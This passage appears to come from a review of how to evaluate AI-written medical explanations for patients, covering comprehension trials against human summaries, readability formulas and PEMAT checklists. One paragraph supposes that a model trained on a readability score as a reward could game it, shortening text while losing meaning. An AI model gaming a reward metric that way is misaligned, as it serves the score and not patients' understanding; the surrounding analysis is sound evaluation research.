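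Readers fully stated 45.7% of the points after reading the AI letter, compared with 38.5% after the original. The gain was largest for medication, where the share rose from 50.8% to 66.9%. GPT-4 had explained what the drugs were for, while the original listed them in a table. For advice on lifestyle and managing the disease, the share rose only from 39.7% to 42.6%. Even with the AI letter in front of them, readers left out about a quarter of the points.

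The main analysis also favored the AI by excluding from both letters' scores the five of 72 points that GPT-4 had left out. For a hospital, these omissions are failures, because a patient cannot learn a warning from a letter that leaves it out. If readers of the AI letter could state none of the five, and readers of the original stated them as often as the other points, the AI's lead would shrink from 7 percentage points to about 4. Holderried and colleagues report that the overall pattern stayed the same when they included all 72 points.

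AI-written explanations can contain errors as well as omissions. The ASCO Post, a newspaper for cancer specialists, describes a Munich trial in which a language model simplified scan reports for patients with cancer. The researchers found that the model had introduced clinically relevant errors.

### Comparisons with human plain-language summaries

In *Are LLM-generated plain language summaries truly understandable?*, Guo, Sohn and colleagues (2025) took 50 biomedical abstracts that already had published plain-language summaries written by people, and had GPT-4 write six more summaries of each. One prompt gave no particular goal, four each asked for one quality (simplicity, informativeness, coherence or faithfulness to the source), and one asked for all four. The 150 participants, recruited from Mechanical Turk, saw one version of a summary, answered three multiple-choice questions about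 the study's motivation, methods and results, and rated the text.

Participants rated the human and AI summaries similarly, except that the version written to be informative scored significantly lower for background information. Three readability formulas rated all the AI summaries as easier than the human ones. Yet readers of the human summaries answered significantly more questions correctly. A developer who checked only the ratings and formulas would have concluded that GPT-4 was at least as good as the human writers.

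In *ChatGPT-4o Compared With Human Researchers in Writing Plain-Language Summaries for Cochrane Reviews*, Ágústsdóttir, Rosenberg and Baker (2025) reached roughly that conclusion from ratings. Cochrane publishes reviews of medical evidence, each with a plain-language summary. Thirteen assessors, eleven of them laypeople, gave the AI summaries a median readability score two points higher than the human ones. This result is compatible with Guo's, since readers can find a text pleasant to read and still miss its main point.

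Two features of Guo's trial make the human advantage less certain. About three quarters of the participants had at least a bachelor's degree, so the result may not apply to weak readers. Another language model, Llama 3, drafted the questions, and people then reviewed them. If Llama 3 worked from the human summaries, the questions would favor those summaries, because GPT-4 may have chosen different details from the abstract.

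The quality of the replies is also doubtful. Guo and colleagues collected 1,750 responses, of which 1,346 were complete. They then made a stricter set of 459 by removing responses that failed an attention check, along with the fastest and slowest quarters. The main result, an advantage for human-written summaries, used all 1,346 complete responses, so it may include people who weren't paying attention. Some participants called themselves experts on a summary's topic although the researchers had excluded anyone with medical training, and these "experts" answered the fewest questions correctly. Careless replies usually make differences between texts look smaller, so they are unlikely to have created the human advantage.

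The stricter set leaves out the slowest quarter of participants. This probably removed some of the most careful readers, because participants who took longer tended to understand more.

### Ratings and automated metrics

Guo and colleagues used the stricter set to test which measures predict comprehension, and found that all five kinds of rating did. When a rating was one standard deviation higher, the share of correct answers was about 4 to 5 percentage points higher. This is consistent with the finding that human and AI summaries got similar ratings. Ratings can reflect some of the variation in comprehension between one reading and the next without reflecting a difference between two kinds of text, perhaps because AI prose is fluent whether or not readers understand it.

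Of ten automated metrics, only QAEval significantly predicted how many questions readers answered correctly. A QAEval score one standard deviation higher was associated with an increase of about 4 points in correct answers. QAEval generates questions and answers from a reference text, then tests whether a model can find the same answers in the summary. This makes it closer to a comprehension test than metrics such as BLEU and ROUGE, which count the words and phrases that a summary shares with the reference.

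Two measures of coherence had effects only slightly smaller than QAEval's and narrowly missed significance (p = 0.053). These measures use a language model to estimate how well each sentence fits the topic or follows from the ones before. In the full set of 1,346 responses, five of the ten metrics were significant, including both coherence measures and ROUGE. Having fewer responses to analyze therefore partly explains why only QAEval was significant in the smaller set.

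QAEval's correlation with comprehension may also be partly due to its reference text. If the reference is the human summary, that summary will score close to the maximum because it is being compared with itself. Since readers did better with human summaries, QAEval scores would then correlate with comprehension even if they did not distinguish clear AI summaries from confusing ones. QAEval also requires a good human-written reference, which does not exist for most chatbot answers.

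### When no significant difference is found

Researchers ran a randomized trial at the University Hospital of Split, in Croatia, with 133 patients whose breast cancer had not spread. Between October 2025 and February 2026, 67 patients read Cochrane's summaries in Croatian and 66 read summaries by ChatGPT-4o, without knowing which they had. Each patient read about exercise during treatment and psychological support. The main outcome was how strongly patients intended to follow what they had read about, on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers also measured comprehension, trust, clarity and confidence in deciding.

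They found no significant overall difference on any of these. With so few patients, though, that does not show that ChatGPT-4o's summaries are as good as Cochrane's. Suppose, with invented numbers, that comprehension scores run from 0 to 100 with a standard deviation of 20. With groups of 67 and 66, the difference between the averages has a standard error of

20 × √(1/67 + 1/66) ≈ 3.5 points.

If the AI summaries really lowered comprehension by 5 points, a trial of this size would miss it about 70% of the time.

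An equivalence test works like the test of whether an AI's text is no worse than a leaflet, but in both directions. If the largest acceptable difference, or margin, is m, the researcher has to reject both the claim that the AI text is worse by at least m and the claim that it is better by at least m. Rejecting both at the 5% level means that the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between −m and +m. In the invented example, that interval extends 5.7 points either side of the observed difference, so a margin of 5 would be impossible to meet even if the two averages were identical. With a margin of 10, the summaries would pass if the averages were less than about 4.3 points apart.

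The Split researchers' equivalence test supported equivalence for intention, comprehension, trust and clarity, but not for confidence in deciding. This is better evidence than the lack of a significant difference because it rules out differences larger than the margin. But the researchers added the test after the fact and called it exploratory. Syfrah's *NCT07140107*, a copy of the trial's registration, lists the aim as assessing whether the two kinds of summary differ. An unplanned test has no margin set in advance, and as the example shows, the choice of margin can decide the outcome.

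How the AI summaries compared with Cochrane's on comprehension, intention and confidence also depended on the topic. Patients were significantly more confident after reading the AI summary on psychological support. An overall average can look equivalent even when one AI summary is better than Cochrane's and another is worse. Two topics are too few to tell how often ChatGPT-4o's summaries would fall short on others.

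### A trial with a newer model

*RELAY* (Chan, Han and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5.2, a more recent OpenAI model, and got the best result for AI against human summaries. Fifty people without medical training first read three Cochrane summaries. For three other reviews, they asked a chatbot at least three questions about the abstract, then read a summary that GPT-5.2 had written in light of the conversation. Comprehension scores averaged 9.03 with the Cochrane summaries and 9.83 with the AI ones, a difference of 0.80 (95% confidence interval 0.21 to 1.39). Twenty-seven people did better with the AI and 13 did worse.

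This is evidence that a person can learn more from a session with a current AI system than from a fixed human summary. It does not show that the AI writes better summaries, because participants discussed the topic with the chatbot before reading its summary, and it may have given them some of the answers. They also always read the Cochrane summaries first, so they had more practice by the time they reached the AI part. Chan and colleagues argue that practice does not explain the result, because scores jumped at the switch rather than climbing steadily within either part. But the jump could have come from either the conversation or the summary. A trial could separate the two by letting everyone question the chatbot, then giving half of them the Cochrane summary and half the AI's.

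Only 50 of the 128 eligible people finished all the stages, and all 50 correctly answered a question about health numbers, so they were probably more capable than most patients. Participants rated the AI summaries higher on all nine qualities, but the study found no correlation between their ratings and their comprehension. That seems to conflict with Guo's finding. But with only 50 people, the data are compatible with a correlation as high as about 0.35, so ratings may still give some indication of comprehension.

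Tailoring a summary to a reader can also make it less reliable. In a separate experiment, Chan and colleagues had GPT-5.2 write summaries with and without a profile of the reader. They used the same model to check the added explanations against passages from medical research. The passages supported 64% of the added claims in the general summaries and 51% in the tailored ones. An unsupported claim isn't necessarily false, since the check used only five passages, but a hospital would have more claims to verify with tailored summaries.

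### Why the comparison text matters

The table puts the results side by side. Where possible it converts them to percentage points of the maximum score.

| Trial | Model | Comparison text | Comprehension with the AI text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidroz and colleagues | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Originals from six fields | 4 points higher (biomedical: 15) |
| Kumar and colleagues | GPT-4 | Doctors' discharge notes | 30 points higher |
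| Bert and colleagues, adults | GPT-4 | Discharge letter | 30 points higher |
| Bert and colleagues, students | GPT-4 | Discharge letter | 15 points higher |
| Holderried and colleagues | GPT-4 | Discharge letters | 7 points higher |
| Guo and colleagues | GPT-4 | Published plain summaries | Significantly lower |
| Split trial | ChatGPT-4o | Cochrane plain summaries | No significant difference |
| Chan and colleagues | GPT-5.2 with chatbot | Cochrane plain summaries | Higher, cause unclear |

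These results seem to conflict because the trials compared AI-written explanations with different texts. Suppose that 45% of patients understand the clinicians' note on warfarin, 75% understand the AI's version and 78% understand the hospital's leaflet. A vendor could truthfully say that the AI system raises comprehension by 30 percentage points, but the hospital would lower comprehension by 3 points if it replaced its leaflet with the AI's version.

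The gain from a rewrite depends on how well readers understand the original. Guidroz and colleagues saw a trend toward larger gains on questions that few readers of the original had answered correctly. In the Italian study of adults, the rewrite added 1.67 points out of 5 for people without a healthcare background and 0.46 for those with one, after adjustment for other differences.

Human-written explanations also vary in quality. Review authors or editors write Cochrane's summaries, and they may not be skilled at writing for patients. In Guo's trial, readability formulas did not rate the human summaries as significantly easier to read than the scientific abstracts. A leaflet revised through several rounds of testing would probably be harder for AI to improve on, but none of these trials included one.

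### What a better model could change

Some of the failures above are specific to the models tested. GPT-4's output barely changed with Guo's different prompts, and participants rated the version written to be simple as the least simple. GPT-4 also dropped five safety points from three German letters. Newer models may well follow prompts better and omit less, so Guo's result is only weak evidence that people still write clearer summaries than AI does.

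Chan and colleagues used automated measures to compare several models and found signs of progress. When given a profile of the reader, GPT-5.2 wrote summaries that covered 56% of the questions readers had asked, compared with 40% for GPT-4o. But its summaries differed from the reading level of websites the readers had recently used by 3.6 school grades, compared with 2.7 for GPT-4o. Neither figure measures comprehension, so it is uncertain which difference matters more to readers.

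Other weaknesses come from how the researchers designed the trials, and a better model won't remove them. To separate the effect of the model from the effect of the trial's design, a trial would have to give randomly chosen readers one of four versions of the same material: the technical original, a tested human version, an older model's version or a current model's version. It would need to cover many topics and use questions written from the medical facts. If readers of the current model's version did better than readers of the older model's version on the same questions, the improvement could be credited to the model. Comparing their results with those of readers given the human version would show whether the improvement was enough.

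## Readability formulas and what they miss

In the trial by Guo and colleagues, the summaries that readers understood less well got better scores on readability formulas. This can happen because the common formulas measure only sentence length and word length or familiarity. Researchers still use them to judge AI answers. In *The Biased Oracle*, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) used five formulas as a proxy for how well patients would understand GPT-4o's and Claude 3.7's explanations of a diagnosis, though they acknowledged that a score is not the same as comprehension.

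### Three formulas and one answer

Flesch–Kincaid, which Microsoft Word can calculate, gives a US school grade:

Flesch–Kincaid grade = 0.39 × (words / sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables / words) − 15.59

Words per sentence roughly measures how complicated the grammar is, and syllables per word roughly measures how hard the vocabulary is. The constant at the end puts the result on the school-grade scale, so a score of 8 means eighth grade, or about age 13 to 14.

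SMOG, short for "Simple Measure of Gobbledygook", is popular in health research:

SMOG grade = 1.0430 × √(polysyllables × 30 / sentences) + 3.1291

Polysyllables are words of three or more syllables, and a word counts each time it appears. Multiplying the polysyllable count by 30 and dividing by the number of sentences gives the number of polysyllables the text would have if it were 30 sentences long.

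Dale–Chall uses a list of about 3,000 words that American fourth-graders know:

Dale–Chall score = 0.1579 × (percentage of difficult words) + 0.0496 × (words / sentences) + 3.6365

A word counts as difficult unless it is on the list or is a regular form of a listed word, such as a plural. The last number applies only if more than 5% of the words are difficult. A table converts the result to a grade: 5.0 to 5.9 means fifth or sixth grade, and 6.0 to 6.9 means seventh or eighth.

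The patient's version of the ibuprofen answer has 47 words, 3 sentences and 67 syllables. Its Flesch–Kincaid grade is therefore

0.39 × 47/3 + 11.8 × 67/47 − 15.59 = 6.11 + 16.82 − 15.59 = 7.3

Its five polysyllables are "ibuprofen", "warfarin", "together", "paracetamol" and "pharmacist", so its SMOG grade is

1.0430 × √(5 × 30/3) + 3.1291 = 10.5

The table adds the pharmacist's version, counting "NSAID" as two syllables and "INR" as three.

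| | Patient | Pharmacist |
|---|---|---|
| Words | 47 | 76 |
| Sentences | 3 | 3 |
| Syllables | 67 | 118 |
| Polysyllables | 5 | 9 |
| Flesch–Kincaid grade | 7.3 | 12.6 |
| SMOG grade | 10.5 | 13.0 |

Both formulas put the two versions in the right order for a patient, though a pharmacist would find neither version hard.

Dale–Chall counts the three drug names and "pharmacist" as difficult, which is 4 of the 47 words (8.5%), and gives the patient's version a score of 5.8. If "dose" also counts as difficult, the score rises to 6.1 and the text moves from grades 5–6 to grades 7–8. Depending on the formula, then, the same 47 words rate as suitable for a fifth-grader, a seventh-grader or a tenth-grader.

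### How researchers fitted the formulas

The numbers in these formulas come from reading tests. Researchers measured how well people of known reading ability understood a set of passages, then looked for the equation that best predicted the results from counts of words and sentences. As Gruteke Klein, Frenkel and colleagues (2026) explain in *Eye Tracking Based Cognitive Evaluation of Automatic Readability Assessment Methods*, Edgar Dale and Jeanne Chall used a standard set of school reading exercises in 1948. A passage's grade level was the school grade in which half the students answered at least half the questions correctly.

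Flesch–Kincaid comes from the US Navy, whose manuals were too hard for many of the people who had to use them. For *Derivation of New Readability Formulas* (1975), Kincaid, Fishburne and colleagues tested 531 sailors and other trainees, most of them recent high school graduates. A standard reading test gave each trainee a grade level. The trainees then took a cloze test, in which every fifth word was missing from passages of Navy manuals and they had to fill in the exact word. Each person received nine of the 18 passages, which averaged 170 words. A passage's grade was the reading level at which half the people filled at least 35% of the gaps correctly.

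Kincaid and colleagues wrote that readability formulas are accurate only to within one grade, but on the 18 passages they used for fitting, their new formula's grade differed from the measured grade by 2.1 grades on average. The formula gave 11.8 for a passage on how rope is made, which measured 16.1 on the test. It gave 9.3 for a passage on when to salute, which measured only 5.8, probably because recruits already knew when to salute.

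The trainees' familiarity with Navy vocabulary may also have affected the constants. The older formulas put the passages at about grade 12 on average, while the trainees' results put them at 10.9, so the new formula gives lower grades than the old ones. Kincaid and colleagues suggested that this familiarity partly explained the difference. A patient who has just started taking warfarin doesn't have the same familiarity with medical words.

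SMOG usually gives higher grades than Flesch–Kincaid because G. Harry McLaughlin, who published it in 1969, set a stricter standard of comprehension, which takes more schooling to meet. According to *Online Plain Language Tool and Health Information Quality* (Ayre, Bonner and colleagues, 2024), a SMOG grade is the level at which a reader should answer all the multiple-choice questions about a text correctly. The Navy standard behind Flesch–Kincaid required only half the readers at the stated grade to score at least 35% on a gap-filling test, which is comparable to about 75% on multiple choice.

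*Comparison of Readability Scores for Written Health Information Across Formulas* (Mac, Ayre and colleagues, 2022) scored ten health web pages by hand and found that SMOG grades were higher than Flesch–Kincaid grades on every page, by 0.8 to 3.3 grades and by 2.0 on average. The gap varies because the formulas count different things. For the ibuprofen answer, it is 3.2 grades in the patient's version but only 0.4 in the pharmacist's, whose long sentences raise its Flesch–Kincaid grade. A reported grade level therefore means little unless the report names the formula.

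### Changing the text but not the score

Small edits to the ibuprofen answer show what the formulas leave out.

| Edit | Effect on the reader | Flesch–Kincaid | SMOG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient's version, unedited | | 7.3 | 10.5 |
| Reverse the words in each sentence | Cannot read it | 7.3 | 10.5 |
| Swap "ibuprofen" and "paracetamol" | Takes the wrong drug | 7.3 | 10.5 |
| Delete "not" | Gets the opposite advice | 7.3 | 10.5 |
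| Explain "warfarin" in parentheses | Learns what it is | 7.8 | 10.5 |
| Explain "warfarin" in a separate sentence | Learns what it is | 6.5 | 10.1 |
| Pharmacist's version, unedited | | 12.6 | 13.0 |
| Replace "because" and "since" with periods | Loses the stated reasons | 8.5 | 10.8 |

"Bleed to likely more you make they together" gets the same score as "Together they make you more likely to bleed" because it has the same words and syllables. Any other order would get that score too. Swapping the two drug names leaves every count in the formulas unchanged, but the text then tells patients to avoid paracetamol and take ibuprofen. Deleting "not" removes one word of one syllable, which lowers the Flesch–Kincaid grade from 7.34 to 7.32.

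Readability formulas count a technical term as hard whether or not the text explains it. Adding "a drug that slows blood clotting" in parentheses after "warfarin" helps a new patient, but it lengthens the sentence and raises the grade by about half a point. Putting the same explanation in a separate sentence gives the reader the same information but lowers the grade by almost a full point, because the new sentence is short. Kincaid and colleagues expected a related problem in Navy manuals, where repeating a technical word raises the score even though the technician knows the word well.

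Splitting sentences changes the Flesch–Kincaid grade the most. The pharmacist's version explains that a normal INR does not rule out the risk, "since part of it comes from platelet inhibition and damage to the gastric mucosa". Replacing "since" with a period, and doing the same with "because" in the first sentence, lowers the grade by four. A pharmacist can still work out that the second fact explains the first, but a student might not, and would then have a sound textbase without the situation model that the original wording helps to build.

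Nobody writes backward sentences, of course, and the formulas were never meant to detect false advice. They work as well as they do because writers who choose short words and sentences usually take care over other things too, such as the order of ideas. But this link weakens when the writer is aiming for a good score. A chatbot may do this when told to "write at a sixth-grade level", and so may a model whose developer uses a readability score as a training reward.

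### Whether lower grades help readers

*The Role of Word Difficulty and Sentence Length in Text Comprehension* (Duffy and U'Ren, 1982) tested whether lowering a text's readability grade improves understanding. Duffy and U'Ren rewrote eight passages from a standard reading test, with an average grade of 11.3, in three ways. Simpler vocabulary lowered the average to 9.6, simpler sentences to 7.7, and both together to 5.5. The rewrites followed the usual rules of plain writing, such as choosing more familiar words, rather than just shortening words and sentences to lower the grade.

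Across five experiments with Navy recruits, this drop of almost six grades in readability score made no practical difference to comprehension, with one exception. Recruits who read poorly understood more when Duffy and U'Ren simplified only the vocabulary and took the text away before asking questions. Simplifying the vocabulary had changed the score least, so the size of the change in score did not predict the size of the benefit.

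The recruits did not know the topics and had little reason to try hard, which is when simpler writing ought to help most. But these were general passages from the 1960s, not medical advice, and other studies have found benefits, including one cited by Yao and colleagues in which simpler patient materials improved comprehension. Some of the AI rewrites described earlier also improved comprehension, probably in part because they added explanations, which readability formulas do not measure.

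The trial of the Health Literacy Editor measured the texts without testing any readers. The editor is an online tool from the University of Sydney that highlights long words, suggests simpler ones and shows a text's SMOG grade as the writer edits. Ayre and colleagues randomly assigned 211 people, most of whom worked in health services or government, to simplify three texts using either the editor or their normal methods. The texts, on dementia, cancer and sciatica, were each about 200 words long and written at about grade 14.

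The main outcome, the SMOG grade, averaged 10.0 in the group assigned to the editor and 12.5 in the other group, a difference of 2.48 grades (95% confidence interval 1.84 to 3.12). This comparison probably understates what the editor can do, because Ayre and colleagues gave people who never submitted a revision the score of the original text. Among those who did the task as intended, the averages were 8.5 and 12.3. The task took 65 minutes with the editor and 30 without it.

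The trial is good evidence that the editor helps writers lower the SMOG grade. But some improvement was almost inevitable, because the editor showed writers this grade, which was also an outcome of the trial, and marked the words that were raising it. The editor also measured two other outcomes, the share of complex words and the number of passive sentences. Only two people, both researchers on the trial, judged the texts, without knowing which group had written each one. They rated the editor group's wording 0.44 points higher on a five-point scale and found that both groups had kept the meaning.

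Ayre and colleagues say they are still investigating whether patients would understand the revised texts better. Duffy and U'Ren's results give some reason for hope, since the editor mostly leads writers to replace hard words, and easier vocabulary was what helped weak readers. But those results also give reason not to assume that an improvement of 2.48 grades on a formula will mean any particular gain in understanding.

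### Lists, short texts and other languages

A readability formula gives everyone the same score for a text only if they use the same software. Mac and colleagues ran ten web pages from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention through eight readability calculators. For a page about risk factors for diabetes, Flesch–Kincaid grades ranged from 9.9 to 20.4. Scores for the same page on another formula, the Automated Readability Index, differed by up to 12.9 grades.

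The main problem is deciding where a sentence ends. Headings and list items often have no period, so one program may join a whole list into a single enormous sentence while another treats each line as a sentence. Chatbots use a lot of lists. Suppose that a chatbot gives the patient's version as six lines without periods:

- Do not take ibuprofen while you are on warfarin
- unless your doctor has agreed to it
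- Together they make you more likely to bleed
- For pain, take paracetamol instead
- at the lowest dose that helps
- and ask a pharmacist if you still need it after three days

This version gets a Flesch–Kincaid grade of 4.3 if a program counts each line as a sentence, and 19.6 if it ignores the line breaks. The original, with the same words in three sentences, scored 7.3.

Mac and colleagues got much more consistent scores after they removed incomplete sentences and periods in the middle of sentences. On the diabetes page, the Flesch–Kincaid grades then all fell between 11.0 and 12.2. But this preparation removed more than 20% of the text on half the pages. If the removed text is a list of warning signs, the score doesn't cover the most important part of the page.

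Researchers who score chatbot answers also clean them first. *A comparative evaluation of generative AI chatbots for patient-oriented advice* removed material such as interface text, repeated prompts and advertisements before applying six formulas to advice about diabetic nerve pain. Anyone reporting a score should name the program and say what they removed. It also helps to use one program throughout and check a few of its scores by hand. In Mac and colleagues' comparison, Word's Flesch–Kincaid scores agreed well with the hand calculations, as did the SMOG scores from the Health Literacy Editor and Readability Studio.

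Readability formulas are unreliable on short texts even when the counts are correct. McLaughlin fitted SMOG to samples of 30 sentences. In a text of one sentence, the grade is 3.1 with no polysyllables, 8.8 with one and 11.2 with two. Flesch–Kincaid varies less, but replacing a one-syllable word with a four-syllable word in a 25-word sentence still adds 1.4 grades. Many chatbot replies are only a few sentences long, like the ibuprofen answer, so their grades may depend on whether a drug has a long name.

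The formulas also apply only to English, because their coefficients come from people reading English. The German for "blood clotting test" is one five-syllable word, *Blutgerinnungstest*, while the English phrase contains no polysyllables. A German text would therefore tend to get a higher SMOG grade than an English one that is just as easy for its readers. Some languages have their own formulas, but these can miss improvements too, as the Italian one did in the trial by Bert and colleagues.

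### Reading ease in eye-tracking data

Rudolf Flesch, whose 1948 formula was the starting point for Flesch–Kincaid, would have preferred to base a formula on data about how easily adults read a text, rather than on children's test results, but nobody had collected any. Gruteke Klein and colleagues have now used such data to test 20 ways of scoring readability. They tracked the eye movements of 638 adults, 360 of them native English speakers, reading paragraphs from 30 *Guardian* articles.

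Experienced language teachers had written a simpler version of each of the 162 paragraphs. Each participant saw only one version of any given paragraph, chosen at random, so about 106 people read each version. The researchers measured how long readers looked at each word, how many words they skipped, and how often their eyes jumped backward. Long looks, few skips and many backward jumps are signs of effort.

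Gruteke Klein and colleagues compared the original and simplified versions of the same paragraph, so that differences in subject would not be mistaken for differences in style. An article on banking may take more effort to read than one on football, however well it is written. The researchers calculated how much each scoring method's score changed between versions, and how much readers' eye movements changed. A good method's score should change most where simplification helped readers most.

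None of the 20 methods did this well. They included six traditional formulas, two commercial systems that schools use (Lexile and TextEvaluator), and six language models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Most correlated weakly with the eye movements, and many of the correlations were not statistically significant. The commercial systems were among the worst, and newer methods were no better than older ones. The results were similar for native and non-native speakers, for single sentences and whole paragraphs, and for several ways of prompting the language models.

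Simple properties of words generally did better. These were a word's length, how common it is, and two measures of predictability, of which surprisal was the best predictor overall. Surprisal is

−log₂ p(word | preceding words)

where p is the probability that a language model gives to the word after reading the words before it. A word with a probability of one in eight has a surprisal of 3, and a word with a probability of one in 1,024 has a surprisal of 10. Because it depends on context, surprisal should rise sharply when someone shuffles a sentence. Gruteke Klein and colleagues recommend using it more widely to measure readability.

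A readability formula is a good measure of how much effort a text takes to read, but not of whether readers understand it. Several studies found that simplified texts were easier for native speakers to read but hardly changed how many questions they answered correctly. Many people at the Minnesota State Fair misunderstood "Your nodes are positive", though they may well have read it without effort.

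The test was also demanding, because the teachers' changes were fairly small, shortening the average sentence from 20.8 words to 16.9. A formula that fails this test might still distinguish a leaflet from a journal article. Most of the methods correlated more strongly with eye movements when different texts were compared without controlling for content. Some of that improvement came from differences in topic, so a tester interested in the writing should not count it in a formula's favor. All the texts were news articles, so surprisal may predict reading effort less well for medical advice.

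### What the formulas are good for

Duffy and U'Ren were skeptical of formulas but gave a fair account of why organizations like them. In the 1970s, the US Navy was adding or revising about 400,000 pages of technical manuals each year and could not test them all on sailors. It could not rely on experts either, because they disagreed about which texts were easy to understand. A formula costs almost nothing to use, and the same program gives the same result every time. A company whose chatbot writes millions of answers a day has the same problem on a larger scale.

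Formulas can catch large mistakes. If a system is about to send a patient the pharmacist's version by accident, that version's grade of 12.6 is a good reason to block it. Formulas can also show whether a model changes its style for different readers. When Yao and colleagues told Claude 3.7 that a patient had a high school diploma or less, its explanations averaged grade 6.8 on Flesch–Kincaid, compared with 12.1 for a patient with a medical degree. GPT-4o adapted less, averaging 8.3 and 11.2. Both models used shorter words or sentences for people with less education, but these grades don't measure whether either group understood the explanations.

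Random errors in the scores of single texts mostly cancel out when the scores are averaged over a large collection. *Not too long do read* (Lyu and Ke, 2025) compares 35,626 very short summaries of biomedical papers written by researchers with summaries of nearly all the same papers by five language models. The researchers' summaries averaged grade 15.3 on Flesch–Kincaid, the original abstracts 16.2, and the models' summaries between 18.1 and 23.8. Every model's summaries scored as harder than the researchers' on all seven readability formulas used. A typical human summary was a single sentence of about 25 words, which is too short to score reliably, but the averages describe a real difference in style.

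The counts behind the scores are often more informative than the scores because they show a developer what to fix. OpenAI's gpt-oss had the highest grade, 8.5 grades above the human summaries, and its sentences averaged 38 words, compared with 22 in the human summaries. Since each extra word per sentence adds 0.39 to the grade, sentence length accounts for about six of the 8.5 grades.

Averaging does not help when the formulas disagree. *An Architectural Advantage of the Instruction-Tuned LLM in Containing the Readability-Accuracy Tension* (Githinji, Melliou and colleagues, 2025) compared simplified biomedical abstracts by two AI models and by human experts. Flesch–Kincaid rated the AI versions one grade easier, at 11.7 compared with 12.7 for the human versions, and SMOG also rated the AI versions easier. Dale–Chall rated the human versions much easier, at 9.4 compared with 12.35 for AI.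 The human versions had longer sentences, which Flesch–Kincaid weights heavily, while Dale–Chall depends more on whether the words are familiar. Researchers need to choose a formula before seeing the results, because otherwise they could pick one that favors either set of abstracts.

### What a sixth-grade target can certify

Several large American health organizations, including the National Institutes of Health and the American Medical Association, advise writing patient materials at or below a sixth-grade level. According to *Using Natural Language Processing to Examine the Uptake, Content, and Readability*, the average American reads at an eighth-grade level, so the target allows for some people who read below the average. But there is no agreed formula for measuring the readability of health information, and a sixth-grade level means different things under different formulas.

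A SMOG grade of 6 allows only about one polysyllable for every four sentences. The patient's version has to name ibuprofen, warfarin and paracetamol, so it would need at least 12 sentences to meet the target, even with no other long words. A writer could pad the answer with short sentences or call the drugs "your pill" and "that painkiller", but either change would make the answer worse. The same target is easy to meet with Flesch–Kincaid. Replacing "and" with a period before "ask a pharmacist" lowers the grade from 7.3 to 5.8. The edit does no harm, but it is unlikely to make the answer a grade and a half easier.

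Even when a text meets the target honestly, many of its intended readers may not understand it. By the Navy's definition, a text is at grade 6 if half of the people who read at that level can fill 35% of the gaps. The European rule for leaflets, by contrast, requires 16 out of 20 people to find and understand each important point.

A sixth-grade score means that the words and sentences are short on average, which rules out the densest medical prose. A hospital can reasonably send back for rewriting any patient answer above, say, grade 10 on Flesch–Kincaid before it spends money on test readers. But approving answers by this score alone would be dangerous. The false advice "Yes, you can take ibuprofen with warfarin, as long as you take it with food" scores 6.0, so a hospital that relied only on a sixth-grade limit would give it to patients and reject the correct answer, which scores 7.3.

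## Checklists and readers' own ratings

Readability formulas don't measure whether a text has a clear purpose, explains its medical terms or puts its points in a sensible order. An expert can check for such features with a checklist and score the text as a percentage. Readers can also use a rating scale to report how clear they found the text. Both methods take much less effort than a comprehension test, and researchers often use them to judge AI answers. But both are only proxies for comprehension, because a checklist measures the text and a rating measures how well readers think they understood it.

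### Scoring an answer with PEMAT

The Patient Education Materials Assessment Tool (PEMAT) comes from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ). The version for printed texts has 24 items. Seventeen measure understandability, which AHRQ's *What Is the PEMAT?* defines as whether people of diverse backgrounds and levels of health literacy can process and explain the key messages. The other seven measure actionability, or whether they can identify what to do.

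Under AHRQ's instructions, a rater gives 1 point for a feature that is present at least 80% of the time and 0 otherwise. Some items also allow "not applicable". The score for each scale is

score = 100 × points earned / items rated

where the items rated exclude any marked "not applicable". The table applies some of the understandability items to the patient's version of the ibuprofen answer.

| PEMAT item | Score | Reason |
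|---|---|---|
| Purpose is evident | 1 | The first sentence answers the question |
| Everyday language | 1 | Apart from drug names, the words are common |
| Medical terms defined | 0 or 1 | "Warfarin" has no explanation, but the patient takes it |
| Active voice | 1 | Every sentence is active |
| Numbers are clear | 1 | The only number is "three days" |
| Visual cues mark key points | 0 | It has no bold type or bullets |
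| Visual aids wherever they would help | 0 or 1 | A picture of common ibuprofen packs might help |
| Short sections, headers, summary (three items) | N/A | The text has only one paragraph |

The answer also earns a point each for avoiding distractions, requiring no calculations and having a logical order. The remaining four items are about pictures and tables, which the answer doesn't contain. That leaves ten rated items and a score of 70%, 80% or 90%, depending on how the two debatable items are rated.

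For actionability, the answer earns one point for recommending an action and another for addressing the reader directly. It gets no point for explicit steps, because "the lowest dose that helps" does not specify how many tablets to take. The other two items are for providing a tool, such as a checklist, and pictures wherever these would make it easier to act. The score is between 40% and 80%, depending on how a rater judges those two items.

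Several of these items do not suit a chat reply. Putting "Do not take ibuprofen" in bold would raise the understandability score by 10 percentage points, which is a lot for a formatting change. PEMAT also does not account for follow-up questions, such as a patient asking the chatbot whether Advil is ibuprofen. And it gives credit for everyday language, which makes an answer worse for pharmacists if it replaces a precise term, so PEMAT cannot measure how well an answer suits experts.

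AHRQ warns that PEMAT does not measure accuracy either. The false advice to take ibuprofen with food scores between 67% and 89%, almost the same as the correct answer.

Adapting the checklist to chatbots can produce scores that are hard to interpret. In *Comparative Evaluation of Large Language Models in Explaining Radiology Reports* (Bozer and Pekçevik, 2025), three free chatbots explained 100 reports on medical scans. Two radiologists scored the replies for understandability, with averages of 89.6% for ChatGPT, 84.5% for Gemini and 73.7% for Copilot. Bozer and Pekçevik left out the item on captions for visual aids and divided every total by 16, so ChatGPT's average corresponds to 14.3 points. On the official form, a reply without pictures can earn at most 14, because three items about pictures don't apply. Some replies must have earned points for pictures they did not contain, unless the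 radiologists counted things like emoji as pictures.

### How well raters agree

In the last round of PEMAT's development, two raters scored 46 materials and gave the same answer to 82% of the items on average. Some of this agreement is luck, because two raters who nearly always tick "agree" will usually match. Cohen's kappa corrects for luck:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

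PEMAT's average kappa, which measures agreement between raters after correcting for chance, was 0.57, a level statisticians usually call moderate. On the active voice item, for example, the raters agreed on 88% of materials, but because most materials earned the point, they would have agreed on about 80% by chance. Kappa for that item is therefore (0.88 − 0.80) / (1 − 0.80) = 0.40. Gwet's AC1, another agreement statistic, is less affected when most materials get the same score, and it averaged 0.74.

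With 82% agreement, two raters will differ on about two items out of ten. On a short chat reply, their scores can differ by 20 percentage points as a result. AHRQ suggests that raters score the same two materials separately, discuss their differences, and repeat this with new materials until they agree on most items.

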